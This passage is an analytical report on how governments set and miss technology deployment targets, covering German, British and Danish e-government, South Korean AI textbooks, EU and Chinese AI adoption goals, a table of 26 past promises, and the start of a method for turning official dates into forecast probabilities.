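The government also knew little about how many people used the services. In 2022, it left usage figures mainly to the responsible authorities, which voluntarily sent it regular data on only a few services. By October 2026, 17% of survey respondents had applied for a public service online at least once, up from 13% a year earlier, according to *Online aufs Amt bleibt die Ausnahme* (2026). Reluctance explains only part of this low use, since 57% wanted contact with authorities to be digital as a rule.

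### Britain: available by telephone

Britain had set a target for availability long before Germany did. In a white paper of March 1999, it promised that people would be able to conduct all their dealings with government electronically by 2008. A year later, Tony Blair brought the date forward to 2005.

The figure usually given for Britain is that about 96% of services were online at the end of 2005. It came from the government and is unconfirmed, so any score based on it is provisional. If it is right, Britain narrowly missed its 2005 target, with an attainment ratio of 0.96, but had only a small part of the work left three years before its first published deadline.

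However, "electronically" included the telephone, so a department could make a service available by opening a call centre. Under a similar rule, German authorities would have met much of their target on the day the Act became law. If only complete online transactions counted, Britain's score would be lower, but the headline percentage does not show by how much.

The British target also measured whether services were available online rather than how much people used them. Taxpayers could file their returns online from 2000, but few did in the first years. In 2002, the Treasury added an aim that key services should achieve "high levels of use", without specifying a level. From 2008, the government gave taxpayers a reason to file online by making the deadline for paper returns three months earlier than the online deadline.

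### Denmark: digital post for almost everyone

Denmark's government could set a target for the use of online services because it was prepared to make them compulsory. Its 2011 digital strategy aimed for 80% of written communication between the public and the authorities to be digital by 2015. A 2012 law then required firms to have a digital mailbox for official letters from November 2013, and residents aged 15 or over from November 2014, and both requirements took effect on schedule.

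Residents can apply for an exemption and receive paper letters if, for example, they have a disability, poor Danish or no computer at home. A commonly quoted figure, also unconfirmed, is that roughly one in ten had an exemption when the duty began. If the rest received their official letters digitally, Denmark probably passed 80% for letters from authorities. The share for applications and letters to authorities may have been lower, and counting the letters sent doesn't show how many people read them.

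Making online services compulsory raised their use quickly but shifted some of the work to residents. A digital letter has legal effect once it arrives in the mailbox, even if the recipient never opens it. Someone who cannot manage the system and has no exemption can therefore miss an appointment, a payment or the deadline for an appeal. Many such people rely on relatives, who then see their private correspondence. Estimates suggest that up to about a fifth of Danish adults struggle with digital services. If that is roughly right, many people probably have to use a system they find difficult.

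### Who delivers and who has to use it

Denmark relied on preparation as well as compulsion. It decided in 2003 to put public services online, and its authorities prepared for a decade before residents had to use digital post. Röhl describes how officials changed or replaced unsuitable procedures, working with private partners such as banks. Denmark also had a widely used electronic identity, which Germany still lacked in early 2026. The German Act gave authorities five years, and many of them just added an online form to a procedure that still ran on paper.

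Denmark's task was also narrower, because a single mailbox system can carry letters from a tax office, a hospital or a town hall. The national parliament could require every authority and resident to use it. The German target covered thousands of procedures, and each needed its own form, rules and connection to local software. Britain's central government ran many of the services it counted, including taxes, driving licences and most benefits, so ministers could give orders to the people responsible.

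Online forms and electronic mail were already in common use when the three governments set their deadlines, so all three had diffusion targets, which required spreading existing technology rather than inventing it. Germany's attainment ratio was still as low as that of many plans for driverless vehicles, because thousands of separate authorities had to act and nobody could force them to.

The federal government is now trying to get round this by signing agreements with individual states, including Saxony, which has been the slowest since 2022. In October 2026, the two governments agreed to make five services fully digital in every responsible municipality in Saxony by the middle of 2027 (Menzel, 2026, *Bund und Sachsen bündeln Digitalkräfte*).

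## AI adoption targets in the European Union, China and South Korean schools

South Korea's education ministry planned to make AI textbooks compulsory, as Denmark had done with digital post. It dropped the requirement shortly before the textbooks reached schools in March 2025, and only about 30% of schools adopted them. The European Union and China have AI targets due between 2027 and 2030. It will be hard to tell whether either has met its targets, because European firms can count towards the EU's goal without using AI, and China has not said what its percentages are shares of.

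### South Korea: five months as a textbook

The textbooks were software that adapted exercises to each pupil. The first ones covered English, mathematics and computing for two years of primary school and the first year of middle and high school. According to *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, a summary by the American registrars' association AACRAO, the ministry had planned to make the textbooks compulsory nationwide. It reportedly also planned to add more subjects by 2028.

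The legal status of AI textbooks mattered because South Korean schools must use official textbooks, which the state helps pay for. On 26 December 2024, the opposition-controlled National Assembly passed a bill that reclassified the software as "educational materials", which schools do not have to use. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, vetoed the bill, according to Breezeinflow's *South Korea reverses AI textbook policy after public and legal pushback*, but the ministry made use voluntary anyway. About 50 days before term, schools still did not know what subscriptions would cost, and regional education offices had conflicting policies, according to Asia Business Daily's *50 Days Until School Starts... AI Textbooks 'Lost Their Way'*.

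After a change of government, the Assembly tried again and, on 4 August 2025, passed a law that limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology", according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). Schools could still choose the software but lost state funding for it. In *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*, Asia Business Daily expected adoption to fall to 2–3% the following semester.

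On a lenient reading, the ministry met its target on time, because some schools had the textbooks in March 2025. The attainment ratio was only about 0.3 on a strict reading, which requires every school to have been using them in the chosen years. A slip ratio would mean little here, because it would keep rising every year even though the government has stopped trying to reach the target. Adoption is also expected to fall to 2–3%, so forecasters can't assume that it will only grow.

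Adoption varied widely by region. *South Korea slows down AI education*, an article from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that 98% of schools in Daegu used the AI textbooks in at least one subject, compared with 8% in Sejong. Daegu had voted heavily for President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government made the textbooks the centre of its education policy, while Sejong is more liberal. Schools in both cities could choose from the same products, so software quality cannot explain the gap. The textbooks lost their main political supporter when Yoon lost office in April 2025, after declaring martial law the previous December.

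Teachers and parents also complained that the government had rushed the policy without enough preparation, and they doubted that the software would help pupils learn. In January 2023, only about two years before the launch, the government changed its textbook rules to allow AI software, according to Breezeinflow's timeline. Denmark's authorities, by comparison, prepared for a decade before they made digital post compulsory.

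The total cost is unclear. The ministry was allocating $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). Breezeinflow, a small website, puts the 2023 budget for development, training and infrastructure at 533.3 billion won, or very roughly $400 million. The two sums may overlap, so they should not be added together. Teachers can still use some of the training. Publishers had also invested their own money. They held a joint press conference in July 2025 to oppose the law and warned of layoffs, according to Choi's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025).

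British ministers missed their deadlines for driverless cars partly because the law came too late. South Korea's government had the law and the software in place on time, but its programme later lost its legal backing. A forecaster assessing the South Korean programme in 2024 would have needed to consider who might be in power a year later as well as whether the software would be ready.

### The European Union: any one of three technologies

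In 2021, the European Commission proposed that by 2030 75% of European enterprises should have taken up "cloud computing services, big data and Artificial Intelligence". Under the law that followed in December 2022, enterprises need to take up only "one or more" of the three, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A firm that uses cloud computing but no AI therefore counts towards the target.

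The Commission's latest progress report, from June 2026, tracks the combined goal and also measures each technology against 75%. The figures below come from the annex to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), except the 2023 AI figure, which comes from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The projections assume that governments take no further action.

| Share of EU firms using | 2023 | 2025 | Projected for 2030 | Projected to reach 75% |
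|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | 54.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| AI | 8.1% | 20.0% | 54.3% | 2035 at the earliest |
| Cloud services beyond the basic kind | 39.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 at the earliest |
| Data analytics | 33.3% | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |

About two-thirds of the firms that counted towards the combined goal in 2025 used no AI (63.2% minus 20.0%, divided by 63.2%). The goal therefore resembles China's 2020 target for Level 2 and Level 3 cars, which carmakers met without selling any Level 3 cars. The EU could announce in the early 2030s that it had reached its goal for "cloud, data analytics and AI" while many firms still did not use AI.

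If the projections are right, the slip ratio will be 1.3 under the law's wording, measured from the proposal in 2021. The original wording is stricter but ambiguous. If it meant that 75% of firms should use each technology, the EU would not meet the target until 2047, when data analytics is projected to reach 75%, and the slip ratio would be 2.7. If it meant that 75% of firms should use all three, meeting the target could take even longer.

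The date of 2033 may be too pessimistic. The combined share rose by more than four percentage points a year between 2023 and 2025, but the Commission projects a rise of less than two points a year until 2030. The AI projection is even less certain, because the speed of adoption has changed so much. The share of firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021 and barely changed over the next two years, then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The Commission had wanted it to reach 39.1% by 2025 to be on course for 75% in 2030.

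There seems to be no EU-wide figure for 2026 yet; Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, released the last one on 11 December 2025. In Germany, the share of companies using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from Destatis, the national statistical office. Germany was already ahead of the EU average, so 37% is probably too high for the EU as a whole, but the 11-point rise suggests that adoption was still speeding up.

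The EU cannot make firms use AI, and much of its programme consists of funding and advice. Member states reported plans worth €10.9 billion to support AI, cloud services and data analytics, including €1.4 billion specifically for AI.

The European Commission may also change the target. The law required it to review its digital targets by 30 June 2026. Its report of 17 June said a review would take place "later in 2026" and mentioned possible changes. Even if the targets change, a fair score should still use the 2021 and 2022 wording.

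### China: 70% of what?

On 26 August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" guideline for spreading AI through the economy. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A smart terminal is a device such as a phone, and an agent is software that carries out tasks for its user.

A penetration rate is a share of something, such as people, households, firms or devices. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), in the full translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, does not specify which in the passage that sets the targets. The summary on the government's English website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), does not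 specify it either. Reports that China wants AI to reach "70% of the population" are therefore interpretations. So are claims about 70% of the economy, although the guideline does call for "broad and deep integration" in six fields, including industry and public governance.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. If every new phone qualified as a smart terminal from the start of 2026, and people replaced a quarter of all phones each year, smart terminals would make up 100% of phones sold but only 50% of phones in use at the end of 2027. The share of people who regularly used the AI functions could be much lower than either.

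The guideline's list of smart terminals is also broad, covering connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. If officials count cars with Level 2 driver assistance and measure the share of sales, cars had almost reached the 70% target for 2027 before the end of 2025, at 64.9% of new passenger cars. Household robots, measured by the share of homes that have one, will probably still be far below 70% in 2027.

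Agents add another difficulty because far fewer people were using them than smartphones when the State Council set the target. The target's wording is unclear about whether devices and agents must each exceed 70% or only their combined rate must. With a combined rate, high use of devices could make up for slow adoption of agents.

Officials do not seem to have published a method for measuring either rate. Counting the people who use generative AI would not be a substitute, because someone can use a chatbot on an old laptop, or own an AI phone and never use its AI functions. Dubai's target for driverless trips at least specified all trips in the city as the total, though Dubai officials did not explain how they calculated 20.4%. The AI Plus target has neither a published total nor a published method, so outsiders can't score it, with about a year left until the end of 2027. Whether China announces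 success will depend mostly on how officials choose to count.

### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Even a target that names its total can produce very different results, depending on what counts as use. Four German figures from the second half of 2026 show how wide the range is:

| Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with at least 10 employees | AI technologies | 37% |
| Firms in an industry survey | AI | 57% |
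| People aged 16 to 74 | Generative AI tools | 42% |
| People in a news agency's report | AI | About 80% |

The official figures come from Destatis, whose *42 % der 16- bis 74-Jährigen in Deutschland nutzen 2026 generative KI-Tools* (2026) covers individuals. The higher figures come from dpa-AFX's *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026) and Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a survey by the digital industry's association. Bitkom usually leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which raises its result, and firms interested in technology may be more willing to respond. For individuals, the wider term "AI" probably explains part of the gap, since it can cover translation apps and voice assistants as well as chatbots.

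Eurostat's business survey counts a firm as using AI if it uses at least one of a list of technologies, including software that analyses text, generates images or recognises speech. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Ireland's statistical office (CSO), accordingly reports that 20.2% of enterprises used AI "in some capacity" in 2025. The figures do not measure how many employees use AI, how often, or for what.

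Counting firms in this way favours large ones. In a firm with n employees, if each has the same independent chance p of using AI, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 3%, the formula gives an adoption rate of 26% for firms with 10 employees, 78% for those with 50 and more than 99.9% for those with 250, even though individual workers are equally likely to use AI in all three. The formula is only a rough guide, because employees influence one another and the manager who answers the survey may not know what they use. Large firms also have more money and specialists, but some of the gap between large and small firms would exist without those advantages.

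Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Across the EU, 28% of large firms used AI in 2021, compared with 8% of all firms, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). In Germany in 2026, the rate was 73% for large firms and 33% for small ones, according to Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026). Because small firms greatly outnumber large ones, meeting a target for the share of firms depends mostly on them. The EU's official figures leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the great majority of European businesses, even though the law refers simply to "Union enterprises". Including them would probably lower the rate considerably.

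Surveys of people can give a higher rate of AI use than surveys of firms, even when both cover use at work. According to the Commission, more than a third of EU citizens use AI in their work. Only 20% of firms used it at the time. Both figures can be correct because large firms employ far more people each, and because employees can use a chatbot on their own initiative without anyone reporting it as the firm's technology.

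Regular use is a stricter test of adoption than having ever used AI. The share of people who have ever used it can hardly fall, because someone who opened a chatbot once in 2023 will always count, but the share who used it in the past week can drop if people lose interest. The Korean adoption rate has the same weakness as the business surveys, at least in the regional figures, where a school that took the software for one subject counted as much as a school that took it for all of them.

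Even fewer firms use AI in their core work. In October 2026, 42% of small and medium-sized European companies reported using AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers organise work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Most described their use as limited and experimental. Customer service was the most common purpose, and only 2% fully automated decisions. In Germany, nine in ten of the firms Bitkom surveyed thought they were only beginning with AI.

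The Commission, citing OECD research, reports a similar pattern in manufacturing. Only 7% of EU manufacturers used any AI in 2021 and 11% in 2024, mostly for language and office tasks. Fewer used it for tasks closer to production, such as recognising images or improving processes with machine learning. Eurostat's figures count a manufacturer that uses AI for office work the same as one that uses it to run a production line.

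The Commission thinks the main obstacle for small firms is now turning trials into everyday use, rather than a lack of awareness. It cites a Eurostat survey in which 71% of firms that had considered AI and decided against it lacked the expertise, 53% were unsure of the legal consequences and 49% worried about data protection. But only firms that had considered AI answered that question, so the survey can't show how many others had never thought about it. Those firms also matter for the 75% goal, and training or legal advice may do little for a firm that sees no use for AI.

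## What the cases share and where they differ

The European and Chinese targets for AI fall due between 2027 and 2030, so it is too early to judge whether they have been met. The table covers 26 earlier promises whose outcomes are known. It leaves out forecasts, repeats of the same promise, and targets without a known announcement date, such as Germany's target of ten fully digital services by October 2026. It includes Dubai's paid driverless taxi service, which opened before its end-of-2026 deadline.

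"Late" means the government reached the target after the deadline. "Missed" means it had not reached the target as of the latest evidence, or had given up. Both are measured against the original deadline, so the American railways count as late even though they met the deadline Congress later gave them.

| Promise | Announced | Deadline | Strict | Lenient | Ratio | Penalty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
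| US: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2000 | 2015 | Missed | Missed | Slip at least 1.3 | None | Threshold |
| South Korea: a robot in every home | 2006 | 2020 | Missed | Missed | Slip at least 1.4 | None | Threshold |
| US: civil drones integrated into airspace | 2012 | Sept 2015 | Missed | Late | Slip at least 3.7 (lenient 1.25) | None | Threshold |
| South Korea: Level 3 cars on the market | 2015 | 2020 | Missed | Missed | Slip at least 2.0 | None | Threshold |
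| Britain: cars without a human operator | 2017 | 2021 | Missed | Missed | Slip at least 2.2 | None | Threshold |
| Singapore: driverless buses in three districts | 2017 | 2022 | Missed | Late | Slip at least 1.8 (lenient 1.6) | None | Threshold |
| China: Level 4 in commercial use in some areas | 2020 | 2025 | Met | Met | Slip below 1 | None | Threshold |
| Japan: first driverless service | 2021 | March 2023 | Late | Late | Slip 1.1 | None | Threshold |
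| South Korea: self-driving buses and taxis | 2022 | 2025 | Missed | Met | Slip about 1.3 so far | None | Threshold |
| Japan: driverless services in 50 places | 2022 | March 2026 | Missed | Missed | Attainment 0.2 | None | Threshold |
| South Korea: AI textbooks in every school | 2023 | March 2025 | Missed | Met | Attainment 0.3 | None | Threshold |
| Dubai: self-driving taxis open to the public | 2024 | 2024 | Late | Late | Slip 2.4 (lenient 2.1) | None | Threshold |
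| Britain: pilots without a safety driver | 2025 | Spring 2026 | Missed | Met | Slip at least 1.4 | None | Threshold |
| Dubai: paid taxis without a driver | 2025 | 2026 | Met | Met | Slip 0.4 | None | Threshold |
| Britain: all services available electronically | 2000 | 2005 | Missed | Missed | Attainment at most 0.96 | None | Diffusion |
| US: automatic train braking | 2008 | 2015 | Late | Late | Slip 1.7 | Fines | Diffusion |
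| South Korea: robot market of 4 trillion won | 2009 | 2013 | Late | Late | Slip 1.4 | None | Diffusion |
| South Korea: robot production of 20 trillion won | 2009 | 2018 | Missed | Missed | Attainment 0.29 | None | Diffusion |
| Denmark: 80% of official communication digital | 2011 | 2015 | Unclear | Probably met | Unconfirmed | None | Diffusion |
| Japan: two robot markets of ¥1.2 trillion each | 2015 | 2020 | Missed | Missed | Attainment about 0.65 (factory robots, 2019) | None | Diffusion |
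| Germany: all public services online | 2017 | 2022 | Missed | Missed | Attainment at most 0.04 (lenient 0.18) | None | Diffusion |
| China: half of new cars partly or fully automated | 2018 | 2020 | Late | Late | Slip about 2 | None | Diffusion |
| China: Levels 2 and 3 above half of sales | 2020 | 2025 | Met | Met | Slip 0.6 | None | Diffusion |
| US: thousands of military autonomous systems | 2023 | Aug 2025 | Missed | Met | Attainment below 0.5 | None | Diffusion |
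| Japan: Level 4 services on about ten routes | 2024 | March 2025 | Late | Late | Slip 2.0 to 2.8 | None | Diffusion |
| Singapore: first public shuttle in Punggol | 2025 | June 2026 | Met | Met | Slip 0.7 | None | Diffusion |

Governments met four of the 26 targets on the strict reading and nine on the lenient one, if Denmark's unconfirmed result counts. If the sample were random, these results would be consistent with true success rates of about 6–34% and 19–54%. It isn't random, so these ranges understate the uncertainty. Twelve of the targets are for civilian self-driving vehicles, which depended on the same slowly maturing technology, and six are South Korean.

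The sample is more useful for showing how much the results depend on how strictly each deadline is read. Five of the 26 cases count as met only on a lenient reading. In four of those, this means treating staff on board, undelivered orders, a few schools or an open application form as enough to meet the deadline.

On the strict reading, governments met threshold and diffusion targets about equally often (two of 14 and two of 12). Some labels are debatable, but changing one or two would not create a large gap. The two types differed more clearly in what existed at the deadline. For at least eight of the 12 unmet threshold targets, nothing of the promised kind was running, while governments had partly met every diffusion target they missed or reached late, from Germany's 4% to Britain's 96%.

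Only one target came with fines, so the table cannot show whether penalties work.

### Six recurring errors

Governments often set dates too early for threshold targets. Meeting such a target requires a working machine, a law, a safety approval and a willing operator, and a delay in any of these can delay the result. In Singapore, the developer of the main bus expected its trials to end about a year after the first services were due to open. Britain had no bill when it promised driverless cars, and South Korea's Level 3 date depended on one carmaker. Governments make the same error with diffusion targets when they set dates that require implausibly fast growth. Japan's target for service robots required growth of about 80% a year.

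Some targets were worded broadly from the start, as when Britain let telephone calls count as electronic dealings or the EU let firms count without using AI. A careful reader can spot this on the day of the announcement. In other cases officials loosened the count later, as when the head of the Pentagon's programme included drones that had been ordered but not delivered. Readers can spot that only by comparing the later count with the original wording.

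Officials also announce new targets before anyone has assessed whether the old ones were met. Japan's cabinet approved a target of 10,000 vehicles ten weeks before its deadline for reaching 50 places, and Dubai presented a goal for 2040 before its 2030 goal was due. Planning cycles overlap, so a new target doesn't necessarily mean officials are trying to hide a failure. But Japan also changed the unit from places to vehicles, which makes its two targets hard to compare.

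Deployment can come well after legal permission, and the delay varies too much for a rule of thumb. South Korea allowed Level 3 cars in July 2020, but no manufacturer put one on sale that year. Britain opened applications for driverless taxi permits in May 2026, and no operator had finished the first stage by September. In Japan the delay was only weeks, because the golf carts in Eiheiji were ready when the permit system started.

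Many governments count supply instead of use. Dubai's 144 robotaxis made about 50 trips a day in total. Germany counted online services for years but collected little data on who used them, and South Korea measured its robot programme by sales, which include factory machines and exports.

Governments also make the opposite error of setting a target at or below the existing trend. In 2017, China called for Level 2 and Level 3 cars to reach 25% of new sales by 2025, but Level 2 alone passed 40% of new passenger cars in the first half of 2023. China's goal of 3 million electric vehicles a year was similarly low. Beating such a target is weak evidence of a government's ability to deliver, though some targets look easy only in hindsight. The fairest test is to compare the yearly increase a target requires with the yearly increase just before it was announced.

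Officials may have good reason to prefer easy targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the "ratchet effect" in Soviet planning. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a prudent factory director exceeded the plan only slightly.

### Sincere optimism or strategy?

People are often too optimistic about when they will finish their own work, even when they gain nothing from the optimism. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would submit their final-year theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a slip ratio of 1.6. Even the students' worst-case predictions averaged only 48.6 days.

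In one study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, their own past experience 7%, and possible problems 3%. The British transport department may have reasoned similarly when it said it was "on track" ten months before its 2021 deadline.

Ministers, however, mostly set dates for other people's work, and Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long others would take. If ministers thought like those observers, their dates would be too late instead of too early. The planning fallacy is a more convincing explanation if companies and departments plan their own work optimistically and ministers then repeat those plans.

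Of the 62 students with an external deadline for coursework, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. A government that chooses its own date and faces no penalty for missing it is more like a student making a prediction than one with an external deadline.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) conclude that the best explanation for low cost estimates is that promoters lie to get their projects approved. They compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of cases, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%, with averages of 45% for rail and 20% for roads. They argue that if the errors were honest, overestimates would be about as common as underestimates, and planners would improve with experience. Instead, the estimates were too low in every period they studied.

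The results from the thesis students weaken that argument. Their errors also ran mostly in one direction, and telling some participants in a later study that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference. Biased estimates may therefore reflect sincere optimism. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not conclusively proved deception, which would require interviewing or surveying the people who made the estimates. Their data also cover costs, not dates.

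These cases contain no direct evidence that an official announced a date without believing it. The closest is the German auditors' accusation that the interior ministry embellished its progress, which concerned how the ministry counted that progress. Officials do have motives for announcing early dates, however. A minister who wants investment from carmakers benefits from the announcement at once and may have left office by the deadline.

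Budget forecasts are a cleaner test of official optimism, because governments present them as predictions and not as ambitions. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared forecasts with results in 33 countries, according to NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011). Governments overestimated their budget balances by the following average amounts:

| Forecast horizon | Overestimate, as a share of GDP |
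|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% |
| Two years | 0.8% |
| Three years | 1.5% |

The forecast horizon triples, but the error grows more than sevenfold. Frankel thinks greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Forecasts were even more optimistic in countries with budget rules, particularly in the euro area. He infers that governments about to exceed a deficit limit changed the forecast instead of the policy, much as some officials count deployments more loosely as a deadline approaches. Chile, which created new budget institutions in 2000, avoided this optimistic bias even during booms.

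Deployment deadlines set further ahead also tended to be missed by more, though the evidence is thin. American train braking, South Korea's Level 3 cars, Britain's driverless cars and Singapore's three districts all had at least four years, and all were almost four years late or more. Japan's first driverless service, its ten routes and Dubai's first self-driving taxis had less than two years, and all were less than a year and a half late. But some recent short deadlines are still unmet and could end up being missed by much more, and China met both of its five-year targets for 2025.

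### Ambitious targets as incentives

A superior may also set a high target to make subordinates work harder. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) examines economic growth targets in China, where local leaders compete for promotion partly on growth. In the five-year plans since 1986, provincial targets were generally 10–30% above the national one. Between 2004 and 2015, cities typically added two to three percentage points to their province's annual target.

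The economists explain this with a model of a promotion contest. A leader's chance of promotion is:

own score ÷ sum of all the contestants' scores

In a simple version, a leader's score is the amount by which local growth exceeds the target. Suppose one city grows by 8% and another by 10%. With a 2% target, their scores are 6 and 8, so the leader of the faster-growing city has a 57% chance of promotion. With a 6% target, the scores are 2 and 4, and that chance rises to 67%. The same lead in growth now improves the chance of promotion more, which gives both leaders a reason to try harder.

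If the target is too high, some leaders give up because the chance of promotion isn't worth the effort. Leaders with fewer rivals have better odds, so they will tolerate a higher target. China has 31 provincial units, but the average province has only ten or 11 cities at the next level down. In the model, this smaller number of rivals explains why targets rise at lower levels of government.

Li and colleagues found that provinces with more cities set lower targets, as the model predicts. Places with higher targets also grew faster, and the result for provinces held when the economists used electricity consumption instead of official growth figures. This does not prove the targets caused the growth, because a province expecting a good year may set a higher target.

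A Chinese province's target for AI or robots may therefore reflect competition between officials more than the state of the technology. This explanation fits other countries less well. In Japan, the target for places with driverless services rose from 40 to 50 when the national cabinet took it over from a ministry, so the increase came from higher up in government.

British health services provide better evidence on penalties. All four UK countries set their ambulance services the same target of reaching 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Only England publicly ranked its services on the result and put failing managers' jobs at risk. It was also the only country to meet the target, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009). Three of 32 English services reached 75% in 2000–01, and 26 of 31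 did in 2004–05. Wales missed the target and lowered it to 65%, then 60%.

Some of the improvement reported in England was not real. Bevan and Hood cite an inspection that found evidence of "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services, with slower responses reclassified as under eight minutes. They also note that in 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, though by less than hospitals reported.

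Penalties are likely to work best where the people facing them control the work. Ambulance managers could move staff and vehicles, and American railways could install equipment, but a British transport minister cannot make a developer finish its software. Penalties also give officials a stronger reason to count results loosely. This is a particular risk with deployment targets because the government that sets the target often also measures whether it has been met.

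### What a missed target can still achieve

Officials can fairly reply that a target is meant to influence deployment rather than predict it. An early date may make agencies work faster, attract investment, or help companies, cities and lawmakers prepare for the same year. High prices and low demand for Japanese care robots reinforce each other, and a national target could help break that cycle if both makers and buyers believed it. If driverless buses arrive three years late but would have arrived six years late without a target, the target was useful.

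This defence depends on people believing the date, and repeated misses make that harder. A target can also be so ambitious that people stop trying, as in the Chinese model. The defence also doesn't cover an official's claim that a programme is on track, because that is a prediction. Ambitious targets can waste money too, as in Japan, where local governments spent national subsidies on trials of buses they had no plan to introduce.

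The American goal for unmanned combat vehicles is probably the best example of a missed deadline that was still useful. DARPA cited the goal when it chose self-driving ground vehicles for its first contest. In that race, in March 2004, the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course, according to DARPA (2006). Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and the winner, from Stanford University, averaged 19.1 miles per hour. Applications rose from 106 to 195 between the two races. In 2007, six of 11 teams completed a third contest, in a mock city with moving traffic.

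Two years after that, according to Arrow's *From DARPA to Google*, Google co-founder Larry Page wanted to turn the experience into a product, so he called Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. The resulting project became Waymo.

It is unclear how much of this the goal caused, because DARPA might have chosen ground vehicles anyway. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) wrote that the contests' effects on deployment were not easy to quantify.

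To show that a missed target still sped up deployment, a researcher would need to estimate what would have happened without it. A slip ratio does not provide that estimate. The ambulance comparison suggests a better design, which is to compare how deployment changed in places with similar technology, laws and incomes after only some of them set a target. If deployment accelerated only in the places with a target, and only after the announcement, that would be good evidence that the target helped. Deployment trends in the two groups would have to match before the announcement, because governments may set targets when they already expect rapid growth.

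Deployment should also be measured by someone other than the government that set the target, as it was in the patient surveys. The case would be stronger if records showed that the date changed decisions, for example by leading a ministry to start drafting a law earlier or a company to invest sooner. No study of this kind seems to exist for any of the 26 targets. China's 2020 roadmap gives one small clue, because wireless links between cars missed the same target that Level 2 met.

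### Waymo's growth without a deadline

In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in American cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, citing state regulator data. That is about 51,000 a day, a thousand times as many as Dubai's robotaxis were giving in August. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so mileage would be a poor measure of use.

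No American government appears to have set a date by which driverless taxis should be running. California's regulator introduced permits in stages from 2018, and companies could apply when they thought their cars were ready. Britain named a date first, in 2017, and opened its permit scheme in 2026.

The combat vehicle goal may still have indirectly helped the development of self-driving vehicles. Research & Development World, a trade publication, traces their rise partly to that goal. But a forecaster who took the goal literally in 2000 would have expected unmanned army vehicles by 2015 and would have had no reason to expect self-driving taxis in San Francisco.

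Waymo succeeded without an official deadline in the United States, but that does not prove that deadlines are useless. Cruise had no official deadline there either, and its robotaxi business lost its funding. China set a date for commercial Level 4 services, and companies were running them in several cities by that date. Waymo also had a parent company that could pay for more than a decade of development. A government date might matter more to a smaller developer that has to persuade outside investors its market will exist.

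## How to turn an official date into a probability

Governments met only four of the 26 past targets on the strict reading, so a forecaster should not treat an official date as the most likely date. The record is too small and varied to justify lowering the probability by the same amount for every announcement. The procedure below starts from how similar targets turned out, then adjusts for how the new one differs.

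1. Rewrite the target as a yes-or-no question, once strictly and once leniently.
2. Decide whether it is a threshold or a diffusion target.
3. For a threshold target, start from the share of similar targets that governments met on time.
4. Use past slip ratios to estimate how long a late target might take.
5. For a diffusion target, compare the growth it requires with recent growth.
6. Adjust for penalties, money, finished rules and working services elsewhere.

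### Writing the question

Japan's target of 10,000 automated vehicles in fiscal 2030 could become the question "On 31 March 2031, will at least 10,000 buses, taxis and trucks be in service in Japan with no driver or safety operator on board?" A more lenient version would also count vehicles with staff on board. Each version needs its own probability, because their average would answer neither question. The forecaster should also name the source that will settle the question, since the ministry that set the target may also count the vehicles.

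Japan's target is a diffusion target because driverless services are already legal and running there, though on a tiny scale. South Korea's target of Level 4 cars by the end of 2027 is a threshold target if it means cars sold to private buyers, because such cars are not in ordinary use anywhere.

### A starting probability for threshold targets

If governments met k of n similar targets, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of meeting the next one as:

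(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Governments met two of the 14 threshold targets on the strict reading and five on the lenient one:

strict: (2 + 1) ÷ (14 + 2) = 19%

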